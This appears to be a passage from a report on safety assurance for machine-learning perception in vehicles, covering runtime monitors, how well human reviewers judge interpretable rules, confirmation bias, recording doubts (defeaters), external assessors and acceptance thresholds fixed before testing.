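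Ten collision-free runs alone would show only that the collision rate is below 26 per cent, so the safety claim depends on the proof. All the runs in the table took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and the researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of sharing the lane estimate but not the harm when that estimate is wrong.

A proof of this kind can be used in Littlewood and Rushby's argument if the bound allows for cases where the proof's assumptions do not hold. If w is the share of the detector's failures that occur in such cases, and all of those failures are treated as undetected, the detector and monitor fail together with probability at most p<sub>A</sub> × (w + p<sub>B</sub>). Suppose the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, p<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 1,000, and 30 per cent of the pedestrians it misses are walking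 into the car's path, which the assumptions exclude. The bound is then about 1 in 3,300. Engineers can estimate w by checking recorded failures against the assumptions, which is easier than finding out whether the monitor would have caught each one. They must repeat the estimate whenever they retrain the detector.

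## How people judge the evidence

People still have to judge the evidence from tests, proofs and monitors. An assessor may have to decide whether a list of conditions is complete, or whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the probability that a monitor has a fault. People who argue for readable monitors assume that readable rules improve such judgements, because reviewers understand the rules, notice the faulty ones and act on what they notice.

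The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often reviewers also approve faulty rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making assurance cases more rigorous, recommend weighing evidence by whether it can tell a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

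$$\frac{P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid \text{not } c)}{P(e\mid c)+P(e\mid \text{not } c)}$$

The score is 0 if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and close to 1 if the evidence would hardly ever appear when the claim is false. Suppose reviewers approve 95 per cent of sound sets of rules. If they also approve 80 per cent of faulty sets, their approval scores 0.09, and someone who gave a set a 50 per cent chance of being sound should raise that only to 54 per cent. If they approve 10 per cent of faulty sets, the score is 0.81 and the probability rises to 90 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for safety reviewers, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments with other people and other tasks.

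### Understanding a rule

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up weighted features. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the researchers randomly varied whether the formula used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. A fifth group had no formula. Both versions of the formula gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed between the four groups that had one.

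People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were clearly better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. This supports the assumption that people can understand a short, visible rule, even without training.

People who can state a rule cannot always apply it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants studied heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the data that an AI relied on, and then predicted the AI's decisions. In one group, 14 people named the deciding feature correctly, and 12 of them predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions. In a group with less accurate heatmaps, 17 named the feature but only 8 predicted that well. A reviewer who can repeat a monitor's rule may therefore be wrong about when the monitor will raise an alarm. Assessors could check this with little effort by having reviewers predict the monitor's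 output on a few dozen images before they sign anything.

### Noticing a faulty rule

The formula for apartment prices had a fault that was visible in its weights. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

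Two further experiments suggest why. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, visible weights no longer made a difference. In the last experiment, with 800 people, those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd features of the apartment.

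The participants judged one price at a time, whereas a safety reviewer judges a rule before the system uses it. The visible weights did help the researchers with that second task. They designed the unusual apartments by reading the weight for bathrooms and working out where it would give an unreasonable price, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden formula. Seeing a rule may therefore help someone looking for cases that break it more than someone asking whether each verdict looks reasonable. Reviewers of a monitor could also write down where they expect the detector to fail before they read the rules, as participants did in the third experiment.

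#### Faults that nobody suspects

Finding a fault is harder when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted clues. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

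They then showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). In half of the conditions, participants knew that planted clues might exist, and in the other half they did not. Some participants saw no explanations, while others saw heatmaps, rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer, or concept scores. For a concept score, the user names a concept, such as stripes, and supplies example images, and software measures how strongly the classifier's answer depends on that concept. The table gives the median ratings.

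| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the faulty classifier only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned people to reject it, and only people who had both a warning and concept scores did. A warning alone did not help, since people who received only a warning rated the faulty classifier above the sound one. In separate tests without participants, heatmaps also tended to highlight the planted clue in networks that did not use it.

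The numbers are dated, because the explanation methods are from 2017 and 2018. They also concern after-the-fact explanations rather than rules that a system executes. But concept scores can reveal a dependence only on something a person thought to include, and a readable monitor has the same limit. Even a careful reading of the first TaxiNet monitor would not have revealed that it ignored skid marks.

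Other results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, though it judges them by a computed score rather than by what people find. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which heatmaps raised the share of defects that circuit-board inspectors found from 82 to 93 per cent without slowing them down. In an experiment described in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), people agreed with a model 80 per cent of the time when it had placed a box correctly on an image and 18 per cent of the time when it had not. In both tasks, people could compare the machine's output with what was in front of them. A reviewer who reads a rule such as "unreliable on overcast city streets by day" can't make that comparison without the images behind the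 rule.

People may also stop looking once they have a good enough explanation. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed the rules people had inferred from examples. About a fifth of the wrong answers it could reproduce came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. A reviewer of the fuzzy monitor could similarly settle for "poor light" as an explanation and not ask why the detector copes with darker scenes that have less traffic.

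### Acting on a doubt

A reviewer's doubt about a rule improves safety only if it changes a decision. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature formula than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed the two equally closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment, but the result is still a reason to record what reviewers do with a rule as well as how confident they are in it.

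People can also repair a fault without understanding it. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes eight participants who corrected an image model by turning its internal components up or down. In one task, text in the picture misled the model. Seven participants recognised the problem, six identified the responsible component, and all eight corrected the answer. One corrected it in four attempts without finding either the problem or the component. In a safety review, that would look like a resolved fault, but the model might still fail on an image with a slightly different problem.

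No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given safety engineers or assessors monitor rules with planted faults and counted how many they found. The nearest studies are small and collect opinions. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) reports a two-hour workshop with seven experts, all researchers, on a tool for combining safety and security models. *HiBug2* (2025) had four machine-learning practitioners compare two tools for finding groups of images that a classifier gets wrong. All four preferred the new tool, but the study did not count the faults they found with each.

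### Specifying monitors in practice

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each about the work that comes before any review. The practitioners came mostly from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications, and included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. The researchers grouped the interviewees' difficulties into 17 challenges.

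Five interviewees found it hard to say what a monitor should check and where its limits should lie. One asked what could go wrong when a model's confidence is low. Four could treat the learned component only as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details for commercial reasons. A monitor that uses only outside conditions, like the fuzzy rules, avoids that obstacle, but it needs well-defined conditions, which the interviewees also lacked. One described a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Others worried about the computing power a monitor uses in a car and about the correct detections it blocks.

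One interviewee, a function developer, objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead" and thought the two should provide safety together. Relying on the monitor for safety is defensible when the monitor is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and the Simplex design does this deliberately. The objection is stronger for a learned monitor, because the network's developers may feel less pressure to fix errors that they expect the monitor to catch, even though engineers have not shown that it catches them. Another difficulty is that, in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations, the share of crashes that a monitor prevented changed whenever the network did.

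Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. They expect this would also make monitors lighter and faster, but they have not tested the approach. Their interview sample is small, and the companies' contact people chose the candidates. The interviews also predate ISO/PAS 8800, so the complaint that car standards offered no guidance on learned components is partly out of date.

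### When a monitor has many rules

A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each rule can finish ten rules in under two hours, but 100 take almost 17 hours. A decision tree with 199 nodes, about the size of the largest that Nesterini and colleagues learned for car-following, has 100 leaves, and the path to each leaf is a rule. If 1 rule in 20 is faulty and the reviewer overlooks a fifth of the faulty ones, a review of ten rules misses 0.1 faults on average, and a review of 100 misses one. This assumes that the reviewer is as attentive at the hundredth rule as at the first.

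The apartment experiments give some evidence about how a formula's size affects the people using it. In the first two, people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature formula did worst at predicting its output and at estimating prices. That formula had eight weights and a constant, as does each of the fuzzy monitor's ten rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern only when they looked back at their data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests.

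*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2018 study of 100 people in which longer explanations, with more repeated variables, made people slower and less satisfied. It also mentions a study of 70 people in which the amount of information made no significant difference to how well they did the task. These results suggest that, at least for short tasks, longer explanations slow people down more reliably than they reduce accuracy, but this may not hold for longer tasks such as reviewing 100 rules.

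The rules are also only part of an assurance case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), cases can run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers usually check them by hand, sometimes after having to extract the argument from the documents. The National Academies say that explanations of a network's outputs, like software debuggers, are useful but labour-intensive, and call for methods that scale.

Software could do part of this work. If the conditions of different rules can overlap, ten rules make 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and 100 rules make 4,950. A solver can check all of these pairs, and it would have found the contradiction between the two rules for the self-parking car. But it cannot determine whether "overcast" is the real reason for a detector's errors.

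### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Assurance cases are prone to it because their writers set out to argue that the system is safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research indicating that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Readable rules do not remove the problem. For example, an engineer who expects a detector to struggle at night will readily accept a rule that excludes night driving, and may not ask what else the night-time images had in common.

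#### Doubts on record

The main remedy in Assurance 2.0 is to search for reasons to doubt the case, called defeaters, and write them down. A defeater may weaken the evidence, such as the objection that none of the test drives took place in fog, or contradict the claim, such as a report that the car missed a pedestrian last week. The team must then show that the doubt is unfounded, change the system or the case to address it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes "personal bias has affected the case" among the doubts to consider.

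Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures in between are ignored, so the claim is not useful evidence. The claim has to be that the system passed N tests in a row and that testers observed no other failures. In the Bayesian inference example, a good component got through 1,000 trials without a failure with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.37. On the measure given earlier, a clean run therefore scores 0.46, while the vaguer claim scores about zero.

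One proposal is a countercase, in which a second team argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong doubt to succeed, while the team that wrote the original safety case has to answer every doubt.

Small doubts about individual claims can leave a large doubt about the whole case. If a case rests on 20 independent claims and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the claims are independent and together guarantee the conclusion. For claims that depend on one another, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a method such as Bayesian belief networks, which model the dependence. If the claims support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, Bloomfield and Rushby add up the doubts instead. For 20 claims, this gives a confidence of at least 80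 per cent if the assessor is 99 per cent sure of each, but a lower bound of zero at 95 per cent. They warn that attempts to put numbers on whole arguments have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and showed that each could produce implausible results.

The argument for recording doubts is persuasive, but there is little evidence that doing so leads to better decisions. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and left the usefulness of countercases for later evaluation. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and found that many partial cases mentioned no doubts. It collected six safety arguments, some of them the researchers' own.

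In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) review 46 papers and describe current practice as ad hoc, with doubts poorly documented and hard to audit. They warn that a team could game an audit, for example by listing 20 easy doubts, answering them all and leaving out the one it cannot answer. They propose a standard card that records who raised each doubt, why, where it applies and what risk remains. They have tried the card on two systems but have not yet tested it with users.

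#### Independent assessors

Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a recent external review. The safety case concerned an AI model, but the review method would be the same for a vehicle. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed every doubt they could find and then criticised each other's lists. They found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved doubts. This is a single example, and nobody compared their findings with what a second internal review would have found.

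A second assessor, like a second software version, is useful to the extent that the two overlook different things. If each independently misses a fifth of the faulty rules, only 4 per cent are missed by both. If instead the same fifth look plausible to everybody, the second assessor finds nothing new. Assessors with different training, or with their own test data, are more likely to miss different faults.

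Assessors may also disagree about how to apply the same written criteria. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), two reviewers decided which of 455 papers met the published criteria for a literature review. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging a monitor is a different task, but terms such as "adequate evidence" leave at least as much room for interpretation.

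#### Thresholds fixed before testing

An acceptance threshold protects against bias only if people set it before they see the results. In a test of 299 independent trials with no failures allowed, a component that fails once in 100 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the team may look at the failures afterwards and discount up to two of them, for example because a lens was dirty or the fog was "outside the ODD", the chance rises to 42 per cent. Each excuse may be reasonable by itself, so the team should also decide in advance which trials do not count.

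Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly published their hypotheses before collecting data for their experiments. At least five of the 13 were wrong, including the expectation that people would follow a simple, visible formula more closely. Had they chosen their measures afterwards, they could have reported only that people understood the visible formula better. This shows how registration makes unwelcome results harder to leave out, though it is not a test of thresholds in safety work.

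Companies can also have software enforce a threshold. Nirujan and colleagues describe release systems that automatically block an update if the model misses a required safety level. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use. Automatic enforcement would stop a manager from approving a detector that narrowly failed its recall target. But it would still have released the pedestrian detector with the 50-metre range for use on country roads, because that detector met its requirement.
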